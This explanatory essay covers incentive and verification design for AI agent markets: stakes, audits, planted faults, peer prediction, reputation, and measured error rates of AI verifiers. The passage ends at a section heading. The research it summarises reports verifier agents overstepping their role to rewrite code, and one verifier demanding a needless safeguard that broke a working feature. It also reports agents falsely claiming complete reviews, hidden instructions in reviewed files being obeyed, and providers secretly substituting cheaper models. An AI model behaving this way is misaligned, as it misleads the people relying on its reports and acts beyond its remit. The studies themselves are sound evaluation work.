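The condition covers a single job. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows how it can fail when the same stake covers many jobs. In the services it studies, a provider deposits a stake, runs an AI model for customers and faces random reruns of its answers. A dishonest provider saves money by running a cheaper model. The paper assumes that the provider gets its fee on delivery and loses only part of its remaining stake for each detected fault. The penalty therefore shrinks each time, while the saving from cheating stays the same.

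Suppose the inspector works on such terms, and that audits detect every fault and take a fifth of his remaining stake. A stake of 750 just deters him on the first job, since 0.2 × 0.2 × 750 = 30. After one detected fault he has 600 left, so the expected penalty falls to 24 and inventing the readings earns him 6 more than honest work. To deter him from cheating throughout, the initial stake has to satisfy

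p × α × S ≥ c × (1 + δ × p × α / (1 − δ)),

where α is the share of the stake that each detected fault costs him and δ is, roughly, the chance that the arrangement lasts for another round. With δ at 0.95, he needs a stake of 1,320.

Shang and colleagues applied their model to three existing designs, including *EigenAI*, and estimated that constant cheating would raise a provider's earnings by between 1.5 and 8.2 per cent. They calculated these figures from published prices, not from observed cheating. The estimates may be too low, because the gain from cheating grows with δ, and the calculation uses a δ of 0.95 per day, while the departure rates in the same paper imply at least 0.98.

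Taking the whole stake at the first detected fault would close the gap, but an honest provider would then lose its stake after a single false rejection. Shang and colleagues instead propose more audits after a failed one, penalties that depend on the provider's record, and slower release of the stake. In simulations, these measures cut the profit from cheating by 31 to 54 per cent.

They also measured how visible the cheating was in nine pairs of open models, with a smaller model standing in for a larger one. The audit signal was stronger when the substitute was much cheaper than the promised model. The detection rate therefore depends on the kind of fault, and a stake large enough to deter wholesale substitution may not deter cheating that saves only a little.

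### Why verifiers stop checking

So far the audit rate has been a fixed number, but somebody has to carry out the audits. Suppose each check costs the checking agent's operator k, and the operator receives a reward R for every fault it finds. If a share q of reports is faulty, a check earns q × d × R on average, so checking pays only if

q ≥ k / (d × R).

With k = 2, R = 100 and d = 0.5, the threshold is a fault rate of 4 per cent. When 10 per cent of reports are faulty, each check earns 5 and costs 2. Inspectors notice the checks and become more careful, and the fault rate falls to 1 per cent. Each check now earns 0.5 and still costs 2, so the operator stops checking and approves everything. Once inspectors discover that the checks have stopped, the faults return. Researchers call this the *verifier's dilemma*.

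*opML* (2024), a design for running AI models on a blockchain, calculates where the cycle settles. Both sides end up acting at random, with workers cheating just often enough to make checking worthwhile and verifiers checking just often enough to make cheating unprofitable. In the flat example, with a stake of 250, inspectors would fake 4 per cent of reports and the operator would check 20 per cent.

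Larger stakes therefore do not reduce the share of faulty reports. If the stake rises to 550, checking 10 per cent of reports is enough to deter the inspectors. The operator then halves its checks, and 4 per cent of reports are still faulty. To reduce the faults, the buyer has to make checking cheaper, more accurate or better paid. A reward of 400 would lower the threshold to 1 per cent.

*It Takes Two* (2024) and *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) state the dilemma as a theorem: no reward scheme can create a stable outcome where the worker is always honest and the verifier always checks. An outcome is stable if neither side would gain by changing its conduct alone. If the worker never cheats, the verifier can approve without looking and receive the same rewards at lower cost. Raising the reward for catching cheats does not solve this, because once cheating is rare enough,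 the expected value of any finite reward falls below the cost of checking.

This problem arose early in blockchains. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) explains that the computers maintaining a shared ledger are supposed to check one another's entries without pay while racing to add their own, so they save time by skipping the checks. The paper attributes a July 2015 split in Bitcoin's ledger to this incentive. The operator of a checking agent can take similar shortcuts, such as using a smaller model or having the agent read only the first page.

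### Planted faults

One remedy is to plant errors so that verifiers always have something to find. Truebit, a system designed by Teutsch and Reitwießner, forces the party solving a task to submit a wrong answer in about one task in a thousand. A verifier who reports the planted error wins a jackpot.

Planted errors have to be unpredictable, or verifiers would check only the tasks with prizes. The solver therefore commits to two answers, one correct and one incorrect, before a random number determines which one the solver must submit. That number depends partly on a secret that the solver chose earlier, and verifiers must decide whether to challenge the answer before the solver reveals the secret. The customer receives the correct answer afterwards.

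The buyer could similarly plant faults in reports, for instance by changing one damp reading so that it contradicts the photograph of the meter. If she does this in 4 per cent of reports, checking covers its cost even when every inspector is honest. The rewards cost her 0.04 × 0.5 × 100, or 2 per report, which equals the cost of a check. She still pays for the checking, but the operator can earn the money only by doing it. At Truebit's rate of one in a thousand, the reward in this example would have to be 4,000.

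Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would pay between 5 and 50 times the cost of a task to cover verification. It could cost this much because several verifiers may check the same task, and people may demand more for an occasional jackpot than for steady pay. They expect that experiments will be needed to help set the right rate.

If n verifiers report the same planted error, Truebit pays each of them J / 2ⁿ⁻¹, where J is the full jackpot. Two verifiers get half each and three get a quarter each, so nobody gains by reporting one error under several names. But an attacker who finds a planted error can sabotage the scheme by reporting it under a hundred names, which leaves almost nothing for anyone. Honest verifiers may then give up, and the attacker can submit a false answer that nobody checks. Truebit's defence is for verifiers to keep choosing tasks at random. With an average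 of five honest verifiers per task, the chance that at least one checks the false answer is above 99 per cent, provided that they don't quit after losing a prize.

*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) raises two further difficulties. If only certain parties plant faults, verifiers may learn who they are and check only their work. Somebody also has to cover the stakes those parties lose when verifiers catch the planted faults. The paper considers hiding rewards in correct work instead. For example, the buyer could put a code word on page 61 of the building's accounts, which an agent would find only by opening that page. Like a log, the code word would show only that the agent had opened the page.

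### How verifiers recognise the tests

Online platforms that pay people for small tasks have long mixed *gold questions*, which have known answers, with the ordinary ones. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of answers a worker gives. By that rule, a verifier who judges 100 reports would receive ten with known verdicts.

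Good gold questions are expensive to write, so employers reuse them, which can let workers recognize them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) designed a browser plug-in that lets workers pool coded fingerprints of the questions they see. Gold questions go to many more workers than ordinary ones do, so a question that keeps turning up is probably a test.

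Checco and colleagues simulated the plug-in on the records of a real job, with 336 workers and 29,594 answers. When either gold questions or repeated answers to ordinary questions were scarce, workers could finish in a fifth of the time and still score above the 70 per cent needed to keep the job. In a second, larger job, the time fell by about half. These results assume that every worker takes part. If only one in ten did, the saving would be negligible. The researchers also observed real workers using the plug-in. These workers spent more time on the flagged questions without neglecting the others, so the overall quality of their work rose.

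AI verifiers might not need a plug-in. A company that runs thousands of copies of one checking agent could compare all the reports the copies receive and notice repeated faults. Even a new fault might stand out if a program generates all the faults in the same style.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses which test questions work best when an employer pays workers a bonus for passing them. It concludes that the questions should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary ones. In experiments with people recruited online, questions chosen this way revealed workers' effort better than standard attention checks did.

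Planted faults must be unambiguous, which limits what they can measure. A missing photograph is a clear fault, but experts may disagree about whether a stain is old or fresh. A verifier that catches every missing photograph has shown that it is attentive, but it may still be poor at judging stains.

### Accepting work unless somebody objects

Another way to reduce checking is to accept work automatically and investigate only when somebody complains. Tomašev and colleagues propose such an *optimistic* scheme for markets of agents. The delegatee deposits a stake before starting, and the work counts as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a fixed period. To challenge, the delegator has to post a *bond*, a deposit equal to the stake. If an automatic rule can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and a contract then releases or confiscates the deposits.

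This works best when the panel can establish the facts. In *EigenAI*, a committee reruns a disputed computation, and the operator loses stake if at least two thirds of the committee find that its output doesn't exactly match theirs. The design also includes random reruns that use fewer resources and carry no penalty, so they deter cheating only if someone follows up a mismatch with a formal challenge. A panel can't rerun a computation to decide whether the inspector was thorough.

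Small faults can go unchallenged even when everyone would agree about them. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the value of a challenge as the chance of success times the accused party's bond, minus the cost of challenging. It concludes that honest work is the best strategy, but it assumes that somebody can detect and demonstrate any error at a cost that makes the challenge worthwhile. When the challenger must also risk a bond, the expected gain is

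π × V − (1 − π) × B − F,

where π is the chance of winning, V the amount she would recover, B her bond and F the cost of preparing the case.

Suppose the inspector leaves out a photograph worth 15 to the buyer. She is 90 per cent sure of winning a challenge, which would cost 5 to prepare, and she would forfeit a bond of 100 if she lost. Challenging him would lose her 1.5 on average (13.5 − 10 − 5). If he had invented all the readings and she could recover 250, she would gain 210 on average. An inspector who knows this can safely leave one photograph out of every report. If the bond equalled the disputed amount, the buyer would gain 7 on average by challenging the missing photograph, but small bonds also make it cheaper for a dishonest one to delay payment with a baseless complaint.

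Faults that appear late are harder to deal with. The damp may not show until winter, long after the inspector has recovered his stake. Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, an error found after the dispute period still lowers his reputation but costs him no money. A longer period would catch more faults but tie up more money. If he does ten jobs a week and stakes 250 on each, a seven-day period ties up about 2,500 and a six-month period about 65,000.

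A dispute period also doesn't solve the verifier's dilemma, because somebody still has to examine the work to know whether there is anything to dispute. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes having a language model examine every item first. People who think the model is wrong can stake money to dispute its decision. If a second ruling overturns the decision, they get their stake back with a small reward; otherwise they lose the stake. The paper acknowledges that the system still depends on a single model as judge. If that model makes the same mistake in both rulings, someone who correctly disputes the decision loses money.

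### Paying for opinions that nobody can check

Audits and disputes need a correct verdict to compare the work with. Suppose the reporting agent asks several tenants whether the building's managers are good. It can't look up the answer, so it might pay each tenant whose opinion matches another's. But then the tenants can all earn the full reward if they all say "good" without thinking about it.

Paying for agreement can even distort the answers of tenants who don't coordinate. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) points out that a buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one. If she is rewarded for agreeing with the next buyer, she does better by hiding her complaint.

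Their alternative is *peer prediction*. It uses one person's report to predict what another person will say, and pays the first person according to how good the prediction is. In their numerical example, adapted here from products to buildings, half the buildings have good managers. Tenants have a good experience 85 per cent of the time in those buildings and 45 per cent of the time in the others.

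From these figures, if one tenant has had a bad experience, the chance that another had a good one is still about 54 per cent, so paying for agreement would lead the first tenant to say "good". Under peer prediction, she reports only her own experience, and the organiser uses it to calculate the probability of each report the other tenant could make. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the report the other tenant actually makes.

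| Her report | Predicted chance that the other says "good" | Score if the other says "good" | Score if the other says "bad" | Average score she can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" (true) | 54% | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
| "Good" (false) | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

The truth has the better expected score. To turn scores into payments, the organiser could pay 20 plus ten times the score, which gives an expected payment of 13.1 for the truth and 12.5 for the lie. A larger multiple would strengthen the incentive.

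Miller and colleagues assume that everybody starts with the same probabilities and that the organiser knows them. Tenants' experiences must also be independent of one another, given the quality of the managers. Tenants must care only about their average payment, and each must expect the others to be honest. The last assumption matters a great deal, because if every tenant always says "good", each scores −0.34, while honest tenants average about −0.63. A tenant who says "bad" when all the others say "good" scores −0.62, so nobody gains by being the only one to abandon the uninformative answer.

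A later mechanism, from Prelec's *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004), asks people to give their own answer and predict how others will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30 per cent of tenants call the managers bad when the average prediction was 20 per cent, "bad" scores well even though it is a minority view. *It Takes Two* applies peer prediction to verifiers, whose rewards depend on one another's reports as well as on the faults they find.

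The independence assumption is doubtful for AI agents, since two copies of one model may make the same mistake and be rewarded for agreeing. Peer prediction is also unsuitable for the buyer's twin. Other people's opinions of a windowless kitchen are weak evidence of hers, and rewarding the twin for matching them would push it towards the average answer. The buyer can give the correct answer herself, and Miller and colleagues note that an organiser with its own source of information can pay people for predicting that information. She could therefore answer a random sample of the questions and pay the twin's provider according to how many the twin got right.

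### Reputation and how to abuse it

A good name can replace part of a stake. If a detected fault would cost the inspector future work worth V, the audit condition becomes

p × d × (w + S + V) ≥ c.

If half of all faults are detected, an inspector whose reputation is worth 150 needs a deposit of only 100 instead of 250. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, a public record of past conduct, from trust, each delegator's own standard for a particular job. They would give agents with good records more freedom and impose spending limits and mandatory supervision on the rest.

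An agent can improve its record by taking only easy tasks. Suppose a checking agent judges 98 per cent of sums correctly and 60 per cent of damp photographs. If 95 of its last 100 jobs were sums, its overall success rate is about 96 per cent, and the buyer can learn very little from that about how it would handle her photographs. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with a set of signed credentials for particular skills. The buyer's agent could then ask for a record on damp photographs alone.

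Somebody with a bad record can also start again under a new name. The value of a reputation as a deterrent can't exceed the cost of replacing it, so if a new account is free and clients treat newcomers well, V is close to zero. One person can also open many accounts and have them recommend one another, which security researchers call a *Sybil attack*. Truebit doesn't use reputation and requires a deposit for each identity, though a large deposit keeps out honest newcomers who can't afford it. *EigenAI* chooses committee members in proportion to their stakes. Splitting one stake among many names therefore brings no advantage, but a rich operator gets more seats than a poor one.

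False reports of failure damage good records, and Tomašev and colleagues offer no specific defence against them. Requiring complainants to post a bond would help, as it does in payment disputes. They also describe a case in which an agent is wrongly blamed for faithfully carrying out a client's harmful instructions. They want market audits to separate the agent's failures from the client's.

### Whose money is at stake

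The inspector pays his own penalties, but a penalty on an agent or twin falls on its operator, provider or owner. Who pays matters most for a personal twin. If the buyer's twin rejects a flat she would have loved, and the marketplace confiscates a deposit she paid, she loses both the flat and the money. If the company that built the twin paid the deposit instead, it would have a reason to improve the twin.

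The audit condition therefore applies to AI agents mainly through the people who run them. It fits Shang and colleagues' case well, because an operator chooses whether to substitute a cheaper model and keeps the saving, but it fits honest mistakes less well. Suppose the reporting agent gets 10 per cent of reports wrong, and its operator could lower this to 2 per cent by paying 5 per report for an extra check. The check reduces the operator's expected penalties by 0.08 × p × d × (w + S) per report. If p is 0.2, d is 0.5, the payment w is 50 and the stake S is 250, that reduction is worth only 2.4, so the operator won't buy the check. The stake would have to be at least 575 for the check to cover its price. If no available check or model could reduce the errors, a larger stake would compensate the buyer without improving the reports.

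Penalties can also work by removing bad participants. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) simulated 20 auditors, five of them malicious, who voted in randomly chosen groups of five over 600 rounds. The honest auditors gained stake and reputation, while the malicious ones lost nearly all of theirs. Each auditor's tendency to vote honestly was fixed, so the simulation shows that the rules can remove bad auditors, but not that penalties would improve their behavior. The result also depends on bad auditors being unable to return easily under new names.

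Some designs exempt AI participants from penalties. *TRUST* (2025) describes panels of programs, language models and people that audit the reasoning of AI systems. People can lose money for incorrect votes, and this is more likely for those with poor records. The analysis leaves out the language models because it assumes that they are always correct, but a buyer relying on a checking agent would need to verify that assumption.

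There is little experimental evidence on whether the prospect of a penalty changes a language model's own conduct. In his account of his ARIA project on contracts between agents, Samuele Marro doesn't report whether a penalty clause made either agent more careful. A direct test would give copies of one agent the same set of reports, some with known faults, and vary only the penalty stated in the instructions. If the copies accepted faulty reports at the same rate whatever the penalty, any benefit from a stake would have to come from its effect on the operator.

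## How often AI agents accept faulty work

Stakes and rewards deter bad work only if checks find faults, and the detection rates in the flat examples were invented. Researchers can measure an AI agent's error rates as a verifier by giving it work they already know to be correct or faulty. Most of these measurements come from programming, where hidden tests can show whether the work is correct. None comes from property inspection, so they are only a rough guide to how well the buyer's checking agent would perform.

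### Verifiers in a team of agents

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives programming and data tasks to teams of three agents. A planner reads the full requirements but cannot touch the files. An executor edits the files and runs commands, but sees only a short brief and the planner's messages. A verifier reads the requirements, the finished files and the executor's test logs, then passes or fails the work. Operating-system permissions enforce these limits, so the verifier can't edit the files or run tests itself. A fixed program then grades the work, which passes only if it meets every check.

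To measure the verifiers' errors, the researchers tried three models in every combination of the three roles. They ran each of the 27 combinations three times on each of 25 tasks, for 2,025 runs. Of these, 1,083 produced both a verdict and a grade. The grader failed the work in 778 of those runs, and the verifiers had approved it in 384 of the 778.

| Model serving as verifier | False acceptance | False rejection |
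|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 157 of 432 (36%) | 4 of 121 (3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140 of 233 (60%) | 0 of 98 (0%) |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 87 of 113 (77%) | 16 of 86 (19%) |
| All three | 384 of 778 (49.4%) | 20 of 305 (6.6%) |

An approval was weak evidence that the work was sound. Of the approved submissions, 43 per cent were sound, compared with 28 per cent of all submissions with a verdict. A rejection was much stronger evidence that the work was faulty, because 95 per cent of rejected submissions were faulty.

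The 49.4 per cent false acceptance rate excludes 942 runs that ended without a valid verdict because of timeouts, software errors or unfinished verification. Counting them all as refusals of faulty work lowers the rate to 22.3 per cent. That is a cautious estimate of how often faulty work gets through the whole system, but it is not evidence of better judgement, because the added runs produced no valid verdict. The grader may also be wrong. On a subset of 57 tasks that had passed an audit, the false acceptance rate was 38.7 per cent. The audit confirmed, among other things, that the grader accepted at least one known solution to each task, but no human expert reviewed every task.

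All three verifiers were small, cheap models that are no longer current, so stronger ones may do better. Kim and colleagues also gave the verifiers only one pass over the files and no way to check a suspected fault. In a small pilot, people in the verifier's role were also quick to approve, which suggests the set-up explains part of the result.

The researchers found three patterns in the verifiers' failures. Some verifiers, most often Claude Haiku 4.5, approved the work without looking at the executor's evidence. Others, most often Gemini-3 Flash, repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete without comparing it with the requirements. Others tried to rewrite the code instead of judging it. In a separate comparison, verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times when only their instructions told them to stay in their role, and 72 times when permissions enforced it. Teams passed about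 the same share of tasks either way (43 and 41 per cent), so the pass rates alone would not have shown that verifiers were doing the executor's job.

A verifier can also make the work worse. On 155 tasks with Gemini-3 Flash in every role, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points out of 100. Even a verifier that cannot edit anything can cause harm, because the executor changes its work in response to objections. In one task involving a bug in the web framework Django, the verifier asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the executor broke a working feature while adding it. In another task, the verifier helped by rejecting two attempts that would have broken the program, and the team earned full marks where a single agent had scored 45.

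The average loss may be specific to Gemini-3 Flash, the most lenient of the three verifiers. On a different set of 90 tasks, teams of Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, passed 34 with a verifier and 30 without one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Planted defects and a checker built to find them

Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, tested verifiers on computer networks in which each agent configures one router. Before their system accepts a job as complete, it collects readings from the routers into a dossier. Fixed rules check that each reading comes from the right router and was taken after the last change. A verifier agent then reads the dossier and decides whether it supports the claim that the network works.

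The researchers took six sound dossiers and made four faulty versions of each. The defects were an outdated snapshot, output from an undeclared command, a reading contradicted by a later one, and a monitoring summary presented as raw device output. Two verifiers, running on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, assessed every dossier three times in random order. Both accepted all 24 faulty dossiers every time. A simple rule-based checker rejected all 24 and accepted the six sound ones.

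This comparison favours the rules, because Zhang and colleagues wrote the checker for exactly these four defects and tested it on no others. The result is a good reason to write a rule for any defect that people can define precisely. It does not show that rules would beat an agent at noticing an unforeseen defect. That would need a test on unfamiliar evidence. The 24 dossiers also came from only six originals, so they are closer to six cases than to 24.

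The repeated assessments did show that asking the same verifier again brought no improvement, just as a digital twin can give the same wrong answer twenty times.

### Agents that check their own work

Agents also check their own work before handing it over. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents complete by typing commands into a computer. They identified when each agent first had a complete solution, recreated the files from that moment and ran the official tests on them, so they knew whether the solution the agent went on to check was correct.

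The agents began checking 99.5 per cent of their complete solutions. They detected 61 per cent of the wrong solutions and repaired 49 per cent of the errors they detected. Solutions were wrong 93 per cent of the time when a check reported an error, but right only 52 per cent of the time when it reported none. A self-check that reported no error was therefore little better evidence than an approval from one of Kim and colleagues' verifiers, partly because many of the first solutions were wrong.

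Self-checking still helped. The share of correct solutions rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. Agents that repaired more of the errors they found also completed more tasks, so the benefit depends on repairing faults as well as finding them.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured what happens when an agent's own check misses a mistake. They gave ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, chains of 20 requests for changes to real software projects. Each request began a new conversation but used the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests graded the work on every request, but the agents never learned the results. The models completed between 66 and 84 per cent of the requests, but on average only 51 per cent of the chains ended with code that passed every hidden test.

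The agents declared a request finished once their own tests passed, although those tests hardly lowered the chance of a hidden mistake. Later requests failed about twice as often as they did on clean code. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at the next request 94 per cent of the time when no earlier request was still failing, and 69 per cent when three or more were. Some of this fall occurs because difficult requests tend to follow one another, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when agents started from the developers' own correct code.

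An inspection report can fail in the same way if the reporting agent misreads the scale of the floor plan. The area, the price per square metre and the suggested offer will then all be wrong, even if every later calculation is correct.

### The newest models as reviewers

Cuadron and Gupta also tested whether a second agent could catch these mistakes. Each of the ten models reviewed 1,090 pieces of wrong code, each paired with a correct answer by the same author to the same request. Unlike the verifiers in TeamBench, these reviewers could write and run their own tests. The table shows five of the models, including those with the highest and lowest results.

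| Reviewer | Wrong code approved | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

GPT-6 Astra had the lowest false acceptance rate, but it rejected correct code about as often as wrong code, so its low rate reflects strictness rather than an ability to tell the two apart. Claude Opus 5.5 was best at telling them apart, but it still approved more than three quarters of the wrong code. Across all ten models, reviewers were right 53 per cent of the time.

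Several of these rates are worse than those in TeamBench, even though the models are much stronger, probably because the faults were harder to find. The wrong code came from agents that had already tested their work and considered it finished, so most of the easy mistakes were gone. This makes the test hard but realistic, because a second agent normally sees work that has passed the first agent's own check. Some of the "wrong" code may also have been a reasonable reading of its request, since AI models wrote the requests from the developers' tests and no person has reviewed them all.

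AI reviewers seem to do even worse where no test exists. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. Three leading agents found only 1.3 to 3.9 per cent of the valid concerns that human reviewers raised. People commented on missing content, factual errors and questions of judgement, while the agents mostly commented on the document's structure.

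### Why faults get through

A verifier that relies on the worker's evidence can miss whatever the worker missed. In TeamBench, the verifier had only the executor's test logs, so it had no evidence about requirements the executor had never tested. Similarly, an agent that misunderstands a request will probably write tests that contain the same misunderstanding. Cuadron and Gupta found signs of this problem even in separate reviews, where the three GPT models approved 68 to 82 per cent of their own wrong code but only 37 to 52 per cent of other models'. Shared blind spots are a more likely explanation than favouring their own work, because the researchers had removed anything in the project's history that identified the author.

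Agents also accept faulty work when they don't have all the requirements. For nine of the ten models, the most common type of hidden mistake was breaking something that the request had not mentioned. A reviewer who reads only the request has little reason to look there. Requirements can also get lost as agents pass on the work. In TeamBench, the planner's messages contained 79 per cent of the critical terms in the requirements, but only 24 per cent appeared in the executor's commands and their output. The executor may have understood more than it wrote down, but a verifier that reads its logs instead of the original requirements sees an incomplete version of the task.

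Verifiers also tend to agree with a verdict that someone else has already given. Kim and colleagues had three models judge the same 285 runs twice, once with the grader's verdict in the prompt and once without it. The models' agreement with one another was 0.74 with the verdict and 0.07 without it, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The grader passed 14 per cent of the runs, while Gemini-3 Flash passed 15 per cent with the verdict and 53 per cent without it. A worker's claim that everything is complete could influence a verifier in the same way.

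Instruction files are an extreme case of this problem. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* explains that the reviewing software loads the file under review as its own instructions, and that in several cases it followed the rules it was supposed to assess. A hidden instruction in the seller's brochure poses the same risk.

Sometimes the agents already have the evidence a verifier would need. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In 72 per cent of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. In one example from a simulated company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting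 for a reply, although its screen had twice shown evidence of the mistake.

An AI model labelled these runs and rated its confidence as high for fewer than half of them. The sample also contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents notice such evidence and recover.

### Giving the verifier independent evidence

Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught many of these errors, but they did not test this. Zhang and colleagues tested the value of fresh evidence by replaying 45 sets of commands on live networks. Of these sets, 32 produced a working network and 13 did not. The system could not establish whether the network worked from records showing that the routers had accepted the commands. Once it collected new readings from the routers, it accepted all 32 successes and rejected all 13 failures.

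The source and date of the evidence mattered as much as its content. In another experiment, a verifier that checked only content accepted all 27 faulty dossiers, whose readings were out of date, came from the wrong router or had replaced the originals. Fixed rules on source and date rejected all 27, and adding an AI verifier to those rules changed no decisions. For the flat, a program should therefore compare each photograph's date and room code with the specification before the checking agent looks for damp.

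Access to outside sources can also cause false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested verifiers that look for invented references in academic papers. Those that could search databases caught 97 to 99 per cent of the bad references, but also flagged 43 to 48 per cent of the genuine ones. A cautious rule-based program caught 82 per cent of the bad references and flagged 5 per cent of the genuine ones. The verifiers with database access tended to flag a reference as soon as any one database had no match, even though no database is complete.

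False alarms matter most when faults are rare. Suppose 2 per cent of references are invented, and a verifier catches 98 per cent of those but also flags 45 per cent of the genuine ones. Only about one in 23 of its flags is correct, compared with about one in four at the program's rates. If the registry is offline when the checking agent looks up the inspector's licence, the agent should report that it could not check, not that he has no licence.

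### Tests, and what to do when one fails

Letting reviewers write executable tests helped very little in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. Reviewers ran their own working tests in 94 to 98 per cent of reviews, and every error rate in those reviews was within two percentage points of the rate for all reviews.

*VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on writing programs that check other agents' work. The programs rejected 79 to 96 per cent of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21 to 70 per cent of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score. The models did best at checking whether an agent had called the right tools, accepting 79 per cent of valid work on average. They did worse at checking code (40 per cent) and the final state of a system (28 per cent).

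The danger with generated tests is therefore that they reject good work, especially when a test requires one way of doing a job and the specification allows several. Running each new test on a few reports that the buyer knows are good would reveal this problem before an honest inspector lost his fee.

When a test fails, the worker should be told which one. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents one chance to repair work that had failed verification. Agents told only that the work had failed fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes, while those told which test had failed fixed between a quarter and a half. For the two models that were also tested with repeated rejections, naming the failing test once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that something was wrong.

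Even the bare message helped when it came from a reliable source. Sending it after every failed request raised the average share of completed chains from 51 to 59 per cent, but the repairs also broke more features that had been working. The verifier therefore needs to repeat the earlier tests after each repair. "The bedroom readings contradict the photographs of the meter" is a better message to the inspector than "report rejected", but after he corrects the readings, somebody should check that the rest of the report is still right.

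Training can improve an agent's response to its own errors. Luo and colleagues had a small model produce a solution and a stronger model check and repair it, then trained the small model on the checks and repairs. The small model's success rate on Terminal-Bench rose by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on its size. Training on work done entirely by the stronger model, including its first attempts, was less effective.

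### Making the verifier say what it checked

The buyer could require her checking agent to list everything it examined. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) shows why she shouldn't simply believe the list. The researchers asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to explain how they had scoped the review. They then checked the record of each agent's actions to see which files it had read, counting a file as read if the agent had read even one line found only in that file.

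Agents reviewing sets of files left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In these runs, they claimed a complete review 53 per cent of the time, failed to mention the gap 28 per cent of the time, and disclosed it only about one time in five. Claude Opus 5 disclosed the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 of 59. All the files would have fitted into the models' working memory, so lack of space was not the reason.

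Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects planted in the files at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. Requiring agents to divide the review among helper agents increased the number of files they covered, but most incomplete reviews were still misleading.

A statement of what was checked is therefore useful mainly when a program can compare it with a log, such as the record of pages that the reporting agent opened in the building's accounts. Logs can also be used to find final answers that no agent produced. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 runs of one system and found that in 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent and the surrounding software had then issued such an answer.

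### Where AI verifiers help

A verifier that misses many faults can still be much better than none. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), an AI verifier made a final check on the results of agents handling retail tasks. It rejected 83 of 137 invalid results (61 per cent) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17 per cent). Without those rejections, 57 per cent of all runs would have ended with a false claim of success, instead of 21 per cent. The agents completed about the same share of tasks correctly with or without the verifier, so it helped by stopping bad results, not by improving the work. On a smaller set of airline tasks, it caught the same share of invalid results but rejected 7 of 17 correct ones.

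AI verifiers can also choose among several attempts. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task in an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model, picked one. This raised the success rate from 83.1 to 86.5 per cent. Perfect choices would have raised it to 92.1 per cent, so the verifier got a little over a third of the possible gain. Choosing is easier than approving because the verifier only has to rank the attempts, but it returns one even when all five are faulty.

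*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) combines several of the remedies. It splits finished work into claims, works out what each one requires, runs checks, and keeps the evidence and any unresolved questions. On 445 recorded runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, its verdicts were more accurate than those of the best version of *LLM-as-a-Verifier* tested. It also raised an agent's success rate on three benchmarks. In one case, code that had passed the official test broke a condition in the written task, and the verifier produced an example that anyone can run to confirm the failure.

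The value of an imperfect verifier to the buyer depends on the consequences of its mistakes. Suppose that 20 of 100 reports are faulty and her checking agent has the same error rates as the retail verifier. It would refuse about 12 of the faulty reports and 14 of the 80 sound ones. About 8 of the 74 approved reports would be faulty, so checking would reduce the share of faulty reports from 20 to 11 per cent.

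The 14 unnecessary refusals might do little harm in programming. When Cuadron and Gupta deliberately rejected one correct submission in ten, the share of completed projects fell by at most two percentage points, because nearly all the needless repairs left the code working. A needless second visit to the flat costs more, so the checking agent should ask the inspector for the missing evidence before requesting one.

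## When several verifiers fail together

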